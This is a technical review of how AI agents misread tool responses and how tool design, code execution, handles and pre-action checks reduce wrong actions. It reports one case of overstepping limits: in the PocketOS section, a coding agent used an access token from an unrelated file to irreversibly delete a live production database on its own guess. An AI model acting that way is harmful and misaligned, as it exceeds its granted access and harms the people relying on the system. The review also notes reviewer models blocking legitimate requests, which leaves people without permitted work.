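Barke and colleagues give the most direct evidence. They identified the critical failure in each run, the first from which the agent never recovered, and assigned it one of nine causes. Misinterpretation of tool output was the cause in 20.5% of 39 failed tau-bench runs and in about a third of the runs in each of the other three sets, which covered cloud-service faults, web and file tasks, and a mixture of runs from earlier studies. The 31% in the table combines all four sets. When all three annotators labelled the same 30 runs, they agreed closely (an average kappa of 0.89, where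 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents misread. Only the tau-bench set can be used to estimate that rate. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attempted 115 tasks and failed 39. Misinterpretation caused about eight of those failures, or about 7% of all tasks.

Benchek and colleagues studied the much newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1. Accounting experts helped develop the failure categories and checked that the failures were real. A language model then labelled 74 of the failures and put none under tool use. It labelled 16 as data handling errors, such as filtering or adding up records in the wrong way, and seven as forgetting, where the tested model found a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. In another four, the tested model opened the right file but missed the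 key information.

Some of these would count as misreadings in the sense used here. For example, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. Misreading would account for 27 of the 74 failures (36%) if all three categories counted, and 5% if only the missed information did.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected failures from research papers and from problems developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. None of their 65 failure types closely matches misread output. The nearest, perception interpretation failure, accounted for 34 records from papers and 12 from GitHub. Failures of an external service or tool made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers. Li and colleagues warn that neither set of shares measures how common a failure is in practice. Public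 reports expose faults in execution more readily than an agent's internal decisions. For example, a developer is likely to report an error message but may not notice a wrong price in a fluent answer.

### Why the categories don't match

Some error taxonomies label what the agent did, and others label why. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) found more than sixty named error categories in 27 papers. One taxonomy they review, ToolScan, has seven types of tool-use error, including wrong argument values and invented function names, but none for misunderstanding a response. Another has a separate category for errors in interpreting output. If an agent misreads a response and cancels the wrong order, the error would be a wrong argument value in ToolScan but could be an interpretation error in the other taxonomy.

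Categories with similar names can also differ in scope. The one Barke and colleagues use covers misreading a response, reasoning wrongly about it, and misinterpreting another agent's output. Their category for invented information includes altered information, so a miscopied order number might be counted there.

When a run contains several failures, researchers have to decide which one to blame. The 44 web and file runs alone contained 295 failures. In one of these runs, an earlier study had blamed step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't open a document. Because the system had recovered from that problem, Barke and colleagues blamed step 33, where a different agent tried to read a file at a location that didn't exist. A misreading that the agent later corrects would likewise not count in their shares, although it may have wasted time and money.

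A reasonable estimate is that about a third of the failed runs Barke and colleagues examined involved misinterpretation, broadly defined. There is no comparable figure for current models, and the zero for the three newer ones is due to the choice of categories at least as much as to better reading.

### Fifty lookups in one task

Errors accumulate across lookups as they do in counting. If an agent makes n independent lookups and gets each one right with probability p, the chance that all are right is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per lookup, the chance of getting all 50 lookups right is about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.9% accuracy per lookup.

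Self-correction improves these odds. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they matter, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes 50 lookups, each with a 99% chance of being right, repairing half the errors raises its chance of success from 60% to 78%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 95%. In Gurram's runs where the calls went through, agents still succeeded on about a third of the tasks they had otherwise solved. If agents repaired errors at that rate here, the chance of success would be about 71%.

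But r varies between errors. Tools usually reject a garbled order number but accept the number of another existing order, so agents are least likely to repair the errors most likely to cause a wrong action.

Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands the price field in one response out of a hundred, and then misreads all 50 prices in that response. Each lookup is still 99% reliable, but all 50 are right in 99% of runs and wrong in the other 1%. The average number of errors is the same as if they were independent, but they are concentrated in fewer runs. That is better for a shop that can discard a bad report, but worse for one that pays 50 suppliers before anyone checks the prices.

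One error can also cause the next, as in Gurram's experiment. An agent with the wrong customer ID will fetch the wrong address, orders and balance, even if it reads every later response correctly. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that failure grows non-linearly with the length of a task. Independent errors and errors that cause others would both produce this pattern, so the pattern alone can't be used to tell them apart.

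### Repeating the same task

An agent that handles the same kind of request every day has to get it right every time. A measure called pass^k gives the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of them does. Over a benchmark of T tasks, where the agent succeeds on task i with probability p_i,

pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_T^k) / T

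Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task gets all eight attempts right 43% of the time. For an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, the figure is 90%.

Benchek and colleagues had nine models attempt each of 160 accounting tasks eight times. The table shows the three models with the highest average scores. An attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria, and tasks have about 14 criteria on average. The fourth column shows how often at least one of eight attempts would pass, calculated as if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

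| Model | One attempt passes | At least one of eight passes | Same, if all tasks were alike | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 55% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 47% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% | 2.6% |

The models passed all eight attempts on about 2% of tasks, because their successes cluster on the easier ones. If all tasks were equally hard, they would have done so on fewer than one in a hundred million. Their failures cluster too, so retrying helps much less than the single-attempt pass rate suggests. The models were still unreliable on tasks within their ability. Claude Fable 5 passed about a fifth of the tasks at least once, but it passed only about 47% of its attempts on those tasks, and all eight attempts on only about a tenth of them.

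The scores are low partly because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that earlier models had found hard, and misreading is only one reason for failure. But the clustering also matters for misreading. If two records are easy to confuse, an agent may confuse them on every attempt, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that the answer is right. Using a different model may not help either, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different companies, made the same mistake with the floor area of the lease.

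### When a mistake can be undone

The harm a misreading does depends on what the agent does with it. A wrong statement, such as the T-shirt count, does little harm if somebody checks it before relying on it. A reversible change, such as a new delivery address, does lasting harm only if nobody notices before the parcel leaves. An irreversible action, such as reading one customer's address out to another, leaves no time to catch the mistake. Zhao and colleagues found disclosures of this kind to be much more common than changes to the wrong account.

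The acceptable error rate therefore depends on the action. Suppose one action in a thousand affects the wrong record. The average loss is about 0.09 per action if each mistake costs the shop a refund of 89.00, but 1,000 per action if each mistake destroys data worth a million.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action, and may not be clear from the tool's name. In one tau-bench run that Barke and colleagues analysed, the agent changed the items in an order before the customer had finished listing the changes. The tool locked the order after the first change, so the customer could no longer replace a backpack. The agent had not misread anything, but the lock would also have prevented it from correcting a misread item number.

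### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, as a fix. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request containing the volume's ID, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

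The request resembled the cancellation of the Cardiff order in that the token and the ID were both valid and Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume ID. On this account, the agent made an untested assumption about what the ID referred to, rather than misreading it. It didn't report copying the wrong ID or confusing two records. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, doesn't mention a misread identifier either.

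The agent's explanation is also weak evidence about the cause. A model writes such an explanation after the event, from whatever is in its context, so it may not match what led to the call. The tool responses from before the deletion could show whether the agent overlooked a label listing the volume as production or never received that information, but Crane's post doesn't include them. A misread identifier is therefore only a possible cause, and the incident is better evidence of how few safeguards there were against deleting a database with a valid ID.

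Crane and Abdelwahab give different accounts of how permanent the deletion was. Crane wrote that it had also erased the backups stored on the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced in a 27 April message that Tom's Hardware reproduces. In the meantime, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent Saturday reconstructing the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

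Railway's web dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so the same deletion made there would have been easy to undo. The interface the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

### Who bears the loss

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so a person or company has to bear any loss it causes. If an agent buys the wrong item, the buyer who authorised it will usually have to pay, but keeps the ordinary right to return goods. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A company can also be liable for what its agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares.

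The law is less settled on payments to the wrong account. Rules that protect account holders from unauthorised payments mainly address theft and fraud, and may not cover an account holder who willingly gave the agent access. Whether the account holder can then recover the money from the agent's supplier depends largely on the contract between them.

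## Changing what the tool returns and moving the computation into code

A company that bears such losses usually can't retrain its agent's model, but it can change the tools. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by changing only how the existing tools behaved and keeping the model, its prompts and the users' requests the same.

### Failures after the data has arrived

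Song and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which cover airline bookings, a retail shop, a file system, customer records and medical records. They set aside 20 tasks from each benchmark for a final test. On the other 30 from each, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 failed in 142 runs, which contained 3,656 exchanges between agent and tools. They labelled each failed run by the first step that went wrong, ignoring errors that the agent corrected itself.

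In one type of failure, called tool output processing, the agent has the data it needs but uses it wrongly. For example, one agent collected the handling times of all the relevant customer-service cases, then miscalculated their average. With GPT-4.1, this type made up 25% of the failures in the airline tasks, 67% in retail and 33% in customer records.

Those shares are doubtful. The paper also attributes 45% of retail failures and 83% of customer-records failures to running out of turns or tokens. Each failed run has only one label, yet the shares add up to more than 100%. The paper's counts for GPT-4.1 give 5 of 12 failures (42%) in the airline tasks, 5 of 11 (45%) in retail and 1 of 6 (17%) in customer records.

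Song and colleagues divide these errors into four kinds:

- comparison (33%), such as finding all items below a certain price
- calculation (25%), such as adding up a total price
- retrieval (25%), such as picking out the most expensive item
- sorting (17%), such as finding the flight that arrives first

The percentages could come from as few as 12 errors (split four, three, three and two), so the ranking means little. But none of the examples is a plain lookup of one value, which is consistent with the tests of filtering and aggregation.

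### The isolation test

The researchers then retried some of the failed operations, giving the model only the data each one required. To calculate the average handling time, for example, the model received just the list of times. It consistently got such operations right. Song and colleagues conclude that the model can do the arithmetic but that the rest of the context distracts it, including the system prompt, the user's instructions and other tool output.

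The test supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The isolated prompt listed only the times that belonged in the average, so it removed the step of selecting them as well as the distractions. An agent that overlooks one case would also fail with the full context and succeed with the short list. Song and colleagues don't say how many operations they tested, and they don't report repeating them with the full context as a control. That control matters because a model that gets a calculation wrong one time in five would usually get it right on a second attempt, even with the full context.

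A developer may not need to know whether the agent picked the wrong values or miscalculated, because software that selects the right values and does the calculation removes both possible sources of error.

### What the changed tools returned

Song and colleagues added no new tools. They made five main changes to the existing ones:

- Sorted results: the shop's product tool also returns the products in order of price.
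- Precomputed values: the tool that fetches customer-service cases also returns their average handling time. Previously, the agent had to copy the cases, sometimes more than 200 of them, into a call to a separate averaging tool.
- Record totals: the medical tool gives the number of records that exist and the number the agent has fetched so far.
- Current state: after a change of directory, the file-system tool reports the new directory and lists its contents.
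- Rules: the airline tool shows which reservations the customer may change, and it rejects changes that the airline's rules forbid.

Success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the benchmark. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks the researchers had analysed and 7.0 on those they had set aside, which is a better guide to what a developer can expect on new tasks. The average cost of running the models also fell, by 17.4% for GPT-4.1, 7.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and 17.7% for o3, because the agents needed fewer turns.

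The table adds up the first failures of GPT-4.1 on the 150 analysed tasks.

| First failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used tool output wrongly | 14 | 6 |
| Didn't fetch all the data it needed | 13 | 2 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Broke a rule or applied it wrongly | 4 | 4 |
| Lost track of the current directory | 3 | 1 |
| All | 53 | 32 |

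The medical tasks show the value of returning the total number of records. The original tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often treated that part as the whole. GPT-4.1 failed ten of the 30 tasks because it hadn't fetched all the data, but had no failures of this kind with the new tool.

But four of the medical runs now failed because the agent fetched more data and ran out of tokens. The cost of these tasks rose by 29% to 33%. In the airline and retail tasks, five runs failed because the agent didn't follow the user's instructions, which had not been the first failure in any earlier run. These new failures appeared because the agent got past the errors that used to stop it.

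### Letting the tool filter the records

Precomputed answers help only if the developer has guessed what agents will need. A list sorted by price is no use to an agent that wants the latest delivery date. A more flexible tool lets the agent specify which records and fields to return. In the order-list example, this could work as follows:

1. The agent asks for the open orders of M. Lopez in Leeds, and for four fields of each record.
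2. The shop's database checks all 143 orders, not only the 50 on the first page.
3. The tool returns the matching record, the filter it applied and the number of matches.
4. In a separate call, the agent asks for the number of open orders, and the database counts them.

The response to the first call is short:

```
{ "filter": { "customer": "M. Lopez", "city": "Leeds", "status": "open" },
  "matched": 1,
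  "orders": [
    { "order_no": "48213907", "city": "Leeds",
      "item": "desk lamp", "price": 64.00 }
  ] }
```

The model no longer has to count anything, and the Cardiff order isn't there to confuse it. Kate and colleagues found that cutting responses down to the relevant parts can bring a large gain, but here the agent has to choose the filter itself.

A filter can drop the record the agent needs. Suppose the shop has stored the Leeds customer as "M. López", with an accent, and the agent searches only by name. An exact match on "M. Lopez" returns only the Cardiff order. The match count of 1 is correct for that filter, so it doesn't reveal the missing record. If the agent also left the city out of the fields it requested, nothing in the response shows that this is the wrong customer.

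In this situation, the newest models Zhao and colleagues tested nearly always went ahead. A tool should therefore return the fields that distinguish records even when the agent hasn't asked for them. A wrong cancellation is much worse than a few extra tokens.

Developers can test whether such a change helps before they deploy it. Anthropic recommends test tasks based on realistic data and warns against simplified test environments. It used held-out tasks to compare human-written Slack tools with versions that Claude had improved.

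### Processing the response in code

Many tools belong to another company, so the developer can't add a filter. The agent can then write code that calls the tool and processes the response before anything enters the context. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes one version of this for the Claude models. For the order list, and assuming that the tool accepts a page number, the model might write:

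```
orders, total, page = [], 1, 1
while len(orders) < total:
    reply = json.loads(await list_orders({"page": page}))
    orders += reply["orders"]
    total, page = reply["total"], page + 1

open_count = sum(o["status"] == "open" for o in orders)
matches = [o for o in orders if o["customer"] == "M. Lopez"
           and o["city"] == "Leeds" and o["item"] == "desk lamp"]
print(open_count, matches)
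```

The code runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on Anthropic's servers. Each time the code calls the order tool, it pauses while the developer's software fetches a page. The page goes to the code, not to the model. After three pages the loop ends, and the model receives only what the last line prints, which is one number and one record.

Moving the computation into code saves more context when there is more data. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced this feature in November 2025, gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With code, the model receives only the names and amounts of the two or three people over the limit, instead of more than 2,000 expense items.

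The table shows Anthropic's results from that announcement, its current documentation and *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, which applies the same technique to web pages.

| Test | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Tokens or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge retrieval | 25.6% | 28.5% | not given |
| GIA benchmarks | 46.5% | 51.2% | not given |
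| Web research (BrowseComp), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 24% fewer input tokens (average of two benchmarks) |
| Web research (BrowseComp), Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | same average |
| Project management with 75 tools | no change | no change | 38% fewer input tokens |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | no change | no change | 8% higher cost |

These figures measure success on whole tasks, so they show where the technique is worthwhile but not how many misreadings the code prevented. In the web tests, the code removes irrelevant text from long pages before the model reads them. In τ²-bench, a newer version of tau-bench, each turn needs only one or two calls, so a script saves little. A script is therefore more useful for counting the open orders among 143 than for cancelling one order.

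Song and colleagues at George Mason University (not the Aegis group) tested counting itself. They turned the records in OOLONG, the test of totals over long inputs, into questions such as whether more than 100 different users had reported an error. A Qwen model and a Gemma model wrote Python programs for 1,200 of these questions, and both got every one right. On 94 similar questions whose text fitted into the context, the best direct-reading method scored 57% for Qwen and 80% for Gemma. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

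The programs took an average of 1,260 output tokens for Qwen and 209 for Gemma. The George Mason researchers' own method took about two output tokens. It keeps a running summary of the users in the text, which takes up two kilobytes however long the text is, and gives the model an estimate of how many there are. With that estimate, Qwen got 91% of the 1,200 questions right and Gemma 99%.

### Code that tests the wrong field

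A perfect score was possible because the records already carried the correct labels, so the code only had to read them. In a real shop, the script above may print a wrong count without causing an error. For example, it will leave out any unfinished orders that have the status "awaiting payment".

The model is unlikely to detect this because the records never enter its context. In the IBM comparison of code and direct reading, code was least accurate when the model had only a description of the fields, a situation close to this one. Anthropic advises developers to document the format of each response, including the possible values of a field such as the order status. The script could also print each status that occurs and its order count, which would add a few dozen tokens and reveal the "awaiting payment" orders.

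Code can also select the wrong record. If the model writes `matches[0]` to get the order number, the code takes the first match and ignores the rest. *RubricRefine* (2026) is a method for checking such code before it runs. One of its rules covers tasks that need a single item from a list but don't specify how to choose it. The code must make clear which item it takes, without adding a criterion the task doesn't give, such as the lowest price, and should keep the tool's order if the task relies on it. Relying on that order is reasonable for search results but dangerous when two customers have the same name. In that case, the script should stop if it finds more than one match.

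### Reading in pieces when code can't judge

Some questions depend on what a text means. A program that searched the 143 customers' notes for "late" to count how many complained about late delivery would miss "still waiting for my lamp" and include "sorry for the late reply".

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine code with reading. Their method would handle the question about late deliveries like this:

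1. The harness stores the full text as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only its length, a short sample from the beginning and instructions for using it.
2. The model writes code that splits the text into single notes.
3. For each note, the code calls a language model and asks whether the customer is complaining about late delivery.
4. The code counts the "yes" answers and returns the total.

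Each call involves only one note, and the program makes sure that every note gets a call and keeps the total.

The table shows results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the calls made from the code. The OOLONG part has 50 questions about texts of 131,000 tokens. OOLONG-Pairs is a harder variant with 20 questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. The model has to list pairs of entries that meet a condition, and the score counts both missing and wrong entries. The costs are averages per question.

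| Method | OOLONG | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Code that can't call a model | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Code that can call a model | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On OOLONG, code alone scored lower than direct reading. The entries have no labels, so a program that can't call a model to judge them has to rely on keywords. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder was an exception, scoring 36.0 by direct reading, 43.5 with code alone, and 48.0 when the code could call a model. The differences on OOLONG are uncertain because they are based on only 50 questions, but the improvement on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance.

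Costs vary widely around the average. Half of the runs cost less than a typical direct reading, but a few cost many times more because the model kept trying without finding an answer. Adding levels of calls can raise costs further and lower accuracy. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 26.0 with a second level, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to code errors that carry over into the further calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to unnecessary calls, long delays and very high token use.

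*Recursive Agent Harnesses* goes further by giving each part of the text to a complete agent with its own tools. The main agent writes a script that starts these subagents, which save their results to a shared file. With GPT-5, this method scored 81% on 199 OOLONG questions, compared with 72% for a single coding agent and 64% for Zhang and colleagues' method. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 90%. The paper doesn't report what the runs cost. Each subagent may have to reread the same background text, so the cost depends heavily on how many subagents the main agent starts.

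With GPT-5, the subagents' combined answers still scored lowest on questions with a numerical answer, at 69%, compared with at least 86% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. Small errors in judging individual entries add up, and a count that is off by even one loses points.

A model can also learn to divide a document among copies of itself. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, a small Qwen model learned to do this with each copy limited to 8,000 tokens of context. At 320,000 tokens it scored 47 on OOLONG, almost the same as GPT-5.4, which read the whole document. On counting questions it scored only 40 to 45 at every length. Claude Opus 4.6 used the same approach without special training. It started so many copies that 100 questions cost $300, and its counts were too high.

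### Passing values by handle

Filtering and code reduce what the model reads. A handle reduces what it has to write. For the cancellation, the steps could be:

1. The harness stores each order and shows it to the model with a short label, such as a7x for the desk lamp order in Leeds.
2. The model writes a call to cancel a7x.
3. The harness looks up the label, inserts 48213907 and runs the tool.

Dexter uses six-character codes for identifiers, so the model never writes an order number, for example, and can't swap its last two digits. The same idea can be used for a whole response.

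*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from IBM Research called memory pointers, which puts a layer of software around each tool. When the model calls a tool, the layer replaces any argument that is a pointer with the stored value. It then runs the original tool and, if the result is large, stores it in memory and gives the model a path to it. If the result has several named parts, each gets its own path.

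The experiments used Llama 4 Maverick on two tasks. In the first, one tool describes a molecule as a grid of 2,097,152 numbers, and another uses the grid to search for similar molecules. Without pointers, the task failed because the grid was far too large for the context. With pointers, the task took an average of 1,234 tokens. Copying the grid into the context would have taken about 20.8 million tokens.

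In the second task, the agent had to list the ingredients given in a product's safety data sheet, which was short enough to fit in the context window. Pointers cut average token use from 6,411 to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. Labate and colleagues ran each task 50 times but don't report how often the answers were correct.

Their paths also bring back the risk of copying errors, because the path to the molecule's grid contains a UUID. A miscopied path should at least make the call fail, since it will almost certainly match nothing in memory.

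Pointers of this kind suit data that the model only has to pass on. Labate and colleagues leave to future work how an agent could read part of a stored value. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes one solution, a harness that saves every output to a file and shows the model the beginning, end and full size of long ones. Later code can search the file, for example to recover identifiers that the excerpt left out.

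*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) uses a variable in a running Python program as the handle. The model sees the variable's name, its type, its true length and a few values from each end. For the full order list, it would see that `orders` is a list of 143 records, with the first five and last five written out. It can then write code that works on all 143. The true length makes it harder to mistake the sample for the whole list. But if only three orders have the status "awaiting payment", the ten records shown probably include none of them, and the model may again write a filter that leaves them out.

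### A correct handle to the wrong record

A handle doesn't help the model choose the right record, so a model that has confused the two customers will still cancel the Cardiff order. The handle may even make the mistake harder to notice, because a person checking the log sees a short code instead of an order number they could look up.

Handles that refer to a position carry an additional risk. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, let a model write several calls at once, with later calls using the results of earlier ones. For example, `$1.events[0].id` stands for the identifier of the first event that call 1 returns. The model writes all the calls before seeing any results. In the shop, it could search for M. Lopez and cancel `orders[0]` in the same turn, and which customer's lamp order it cancelled would depend on how the list was sorted.

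Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to use these references and to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 99% of tasks of familiar kinds, up from 53%, and 83% of tasks in an online shop it hadn't seen in training, up from 74%. It used about a third as many output tokens as before. The training covered much more than references, so the gains can't all be attributed to them. Some test tasks referred to a contact in a way that matched more than one person, and none of the trained models learned to ask which person the user meant.

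A handle can also preserve an outdated value. If the harness stored the order list before the discount, the handle still points to the price of 64.00, and a refund tool that uses that price will pay out too much. The harness can avoid this by storing only the order number and fetching the price at refund time, which requires one more call.

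## Checks before an action is carried out

A wrong order number does no harm until a tool acts on it. For example, an agent may be about to cancel order 48213970, the Cardiff order, when the employee asked it to cancel the Leeds one. It may have confused the two customers, or picked the right customer and miscopied the order number. The harness, the tool, a second model or the employee can still stop the call.

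### The form and origin of the number

The easiest check compares the call with the tool's schema. It rejects calls with a missing field, a word in place of a number, or an order number with nine digits. The Cardiff number passes because it has eight digits. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a call looks valid when a model borrows arguments meant for another tool and they happen to fit the schema.

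Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, added a language model that looks for values of the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool requires the ticker AAPL. On simple calls from a standard benchmark, the combined check accepted every correct call and caught every call that broke the schema. It caught 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, depending on the model. But the Cardiff number is an order number, as the tool requires, so it has both the right type and the right meaning.

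The harness can also record every order number that a tool has returned or the user has typed, and reject any other. This is stricter than checking that the order exists, because a garbled number can match a real order that the agent has never seen. The check still does not catch 48213970, because that number is in the list the agent read.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in papers written by AI research agents. Among the numerical claims they labelled by hand, 158 had support in the agent's files and 53 didn't. Of those 53, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A test of whether the value appeared anywhere in the files accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported claims. Claude Opus 5.5, given the best-matching entries, accepted 19. A program that also compared the words around the number with the labels in the files accepted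 seven, but it confirmed only 78 of the 158 supported claims. A harness that blocked everything such a program couldn't confirm would stop about half of the correct values.

### Whose order it is

An ownership check looks up an order in the database to see whether it belongs to the customer the agent is supposed to be serving. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) included this check in a set of rules that software applies to every tool call before it runs. They tested the rules on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench with five Qwen models. Over two sets of runs, the software stopped 1,702 calls, of which 268 concerned something the customer didn't own.

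The benefit was smaller than it appears from those numbers, because many of the stopped calls were repeats or would have failed anyway. Without the software, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 conversations. The checks also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, from 72.7% to 68.9% when a rejection gave no reason. When the rejection named the broken rule and suggested what to do, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly below the rate without the checks.

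In τ²-bench, the system has a record of which customer has logged in. But in the order example, the employee has typed only a name, a city and an item, and both customers are called M. Lopez. If the agent supplies the customer ID for the check, it may take the ID from the Cardiff record too, and then the ID and the order will match. The ID has to come from a source other than the agent, such as the support ticket the employee has open. Even then, the check would miss a mix-up between two orders from the same customer.

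### Has the record changed?

A version check stops a change if the record is no longer the one the agent read. The web's standard form is the HTTP If-Match header. When the server sends a record, it attaches a tag for the current version, called an ETag, and the client returns the tag with its change:

```
DELETE /orders/48213907
If-Match: "v7"
```

If the shop has since applied the discount, the order is now at v8, and the server returns error 412 instead of cancelling it. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, say the main purpose of this check is to prevent "lost updates", where one client unknowingly overwrites another's change. NHS Wales requires its servers to return a different error, 428, if a client leaves the header out. According to http.dev, a client that receives a 412 has to fetch the record again and reconsider the change, because repeating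 the same request will always fail.

A version check lets the wrong cancellation through because the Cardiff order hasn't changed. It can also miss an outdated price. If the agent looked up the Leeds order again after the discount but still uses the old price of 64.00 from its context, the check passes because the harness holds the new tag.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well such checks work on 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting an unused file. They changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field. When the harness held the version, the version check stopped every unsafe write in the main tests but also blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes. Checking only the relevant facts, such as whether the file was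 still unused, stopped the same unsafe writes and blocked nothing after harmless changes. But this check missed all five extra dangers that its rules didn't cover, three of which the version check caught.

Copying errors can also defeat a version check. When the model had to write the version number itself, unsafe writes went through in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the number it wrote matched the new version. The models that copied the number correctly had unsafe-write rates of 1.1% or less. All of these are small models, but keeping the version in the harness removes the risk and takes a fraction of a millisecond.

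The information in a rejection message also affects whether agents retry the unsafe action. Agents retried after 48.2% of rejections when they were told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, compared with 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that likewise returns the current file and a list of changes.

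A decision may also depend on several records. The refund could depend on the order, the discount rules and the customer's store credit, but a version check on the order would miss changes to the other two. *Global Coherence* (2026) points out that version checks give a full guarantee only if the agent records everything its proposal depended on, which is hard for a language model.

### Comparing the current record with the request

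An agent that reads the order again just before cancelling it can overlook the city a second time. Software can make the comparison instead if the cancellation tool also accepts the details that the order should have:

```
cancel_order(order_no="48213970",
             expect={"city": "Leeds", "item": "desk lamp",
                     "price": 58.00})
```

The tool reads the order, finds "Cardiff" and refuses. The same comparison would catch an outdated price, whether the agent overlooked a newer one or the shop changed the price after the agent read it. The comparison fails if the agent copies the expected details from the Cardiff record, so the harness should take the city from the employee's request where it can. Nobody appears to have tested this design on misread tool responses, though it resembles the infrastructure study's check of relevant facts.

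The reading and the cancellation should be a single operation. In a worst-case test, Zheng and colleagues placed a change exactly between a separate check and the write, and 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, because the gap between the check and the write was short. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the two tools into one, so that the model can't spend time reasoning between them.

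### A second model

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second copy of the agent's model to review each call that would change data. The reviewer reads the conversation and the company's rules, goes through a checklist, and either lets the call run or tells the agent what is missing. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that succeeded in all four attempts with this reviewer, with no check, and with rules written in code.

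| Model | No check | Rules in code | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The overall gain is statistically significant, but several single-model results could be due to chance. The coded rules blocked 71% to 79% of the calls they checked, including many legitimate ones, and the second model blocked 37% to 58%. On tasks that required a change, the review added about two to four messages to conversations of around 20. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same checklist, it reached 50%. A GPT-5.4 mini reviewer reached 52% and made each attempt about 13% cheaper.

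False alarms can still reduce an agent's performance. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a reviewer of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on legitimate requests from 92.6% to 84.8%.

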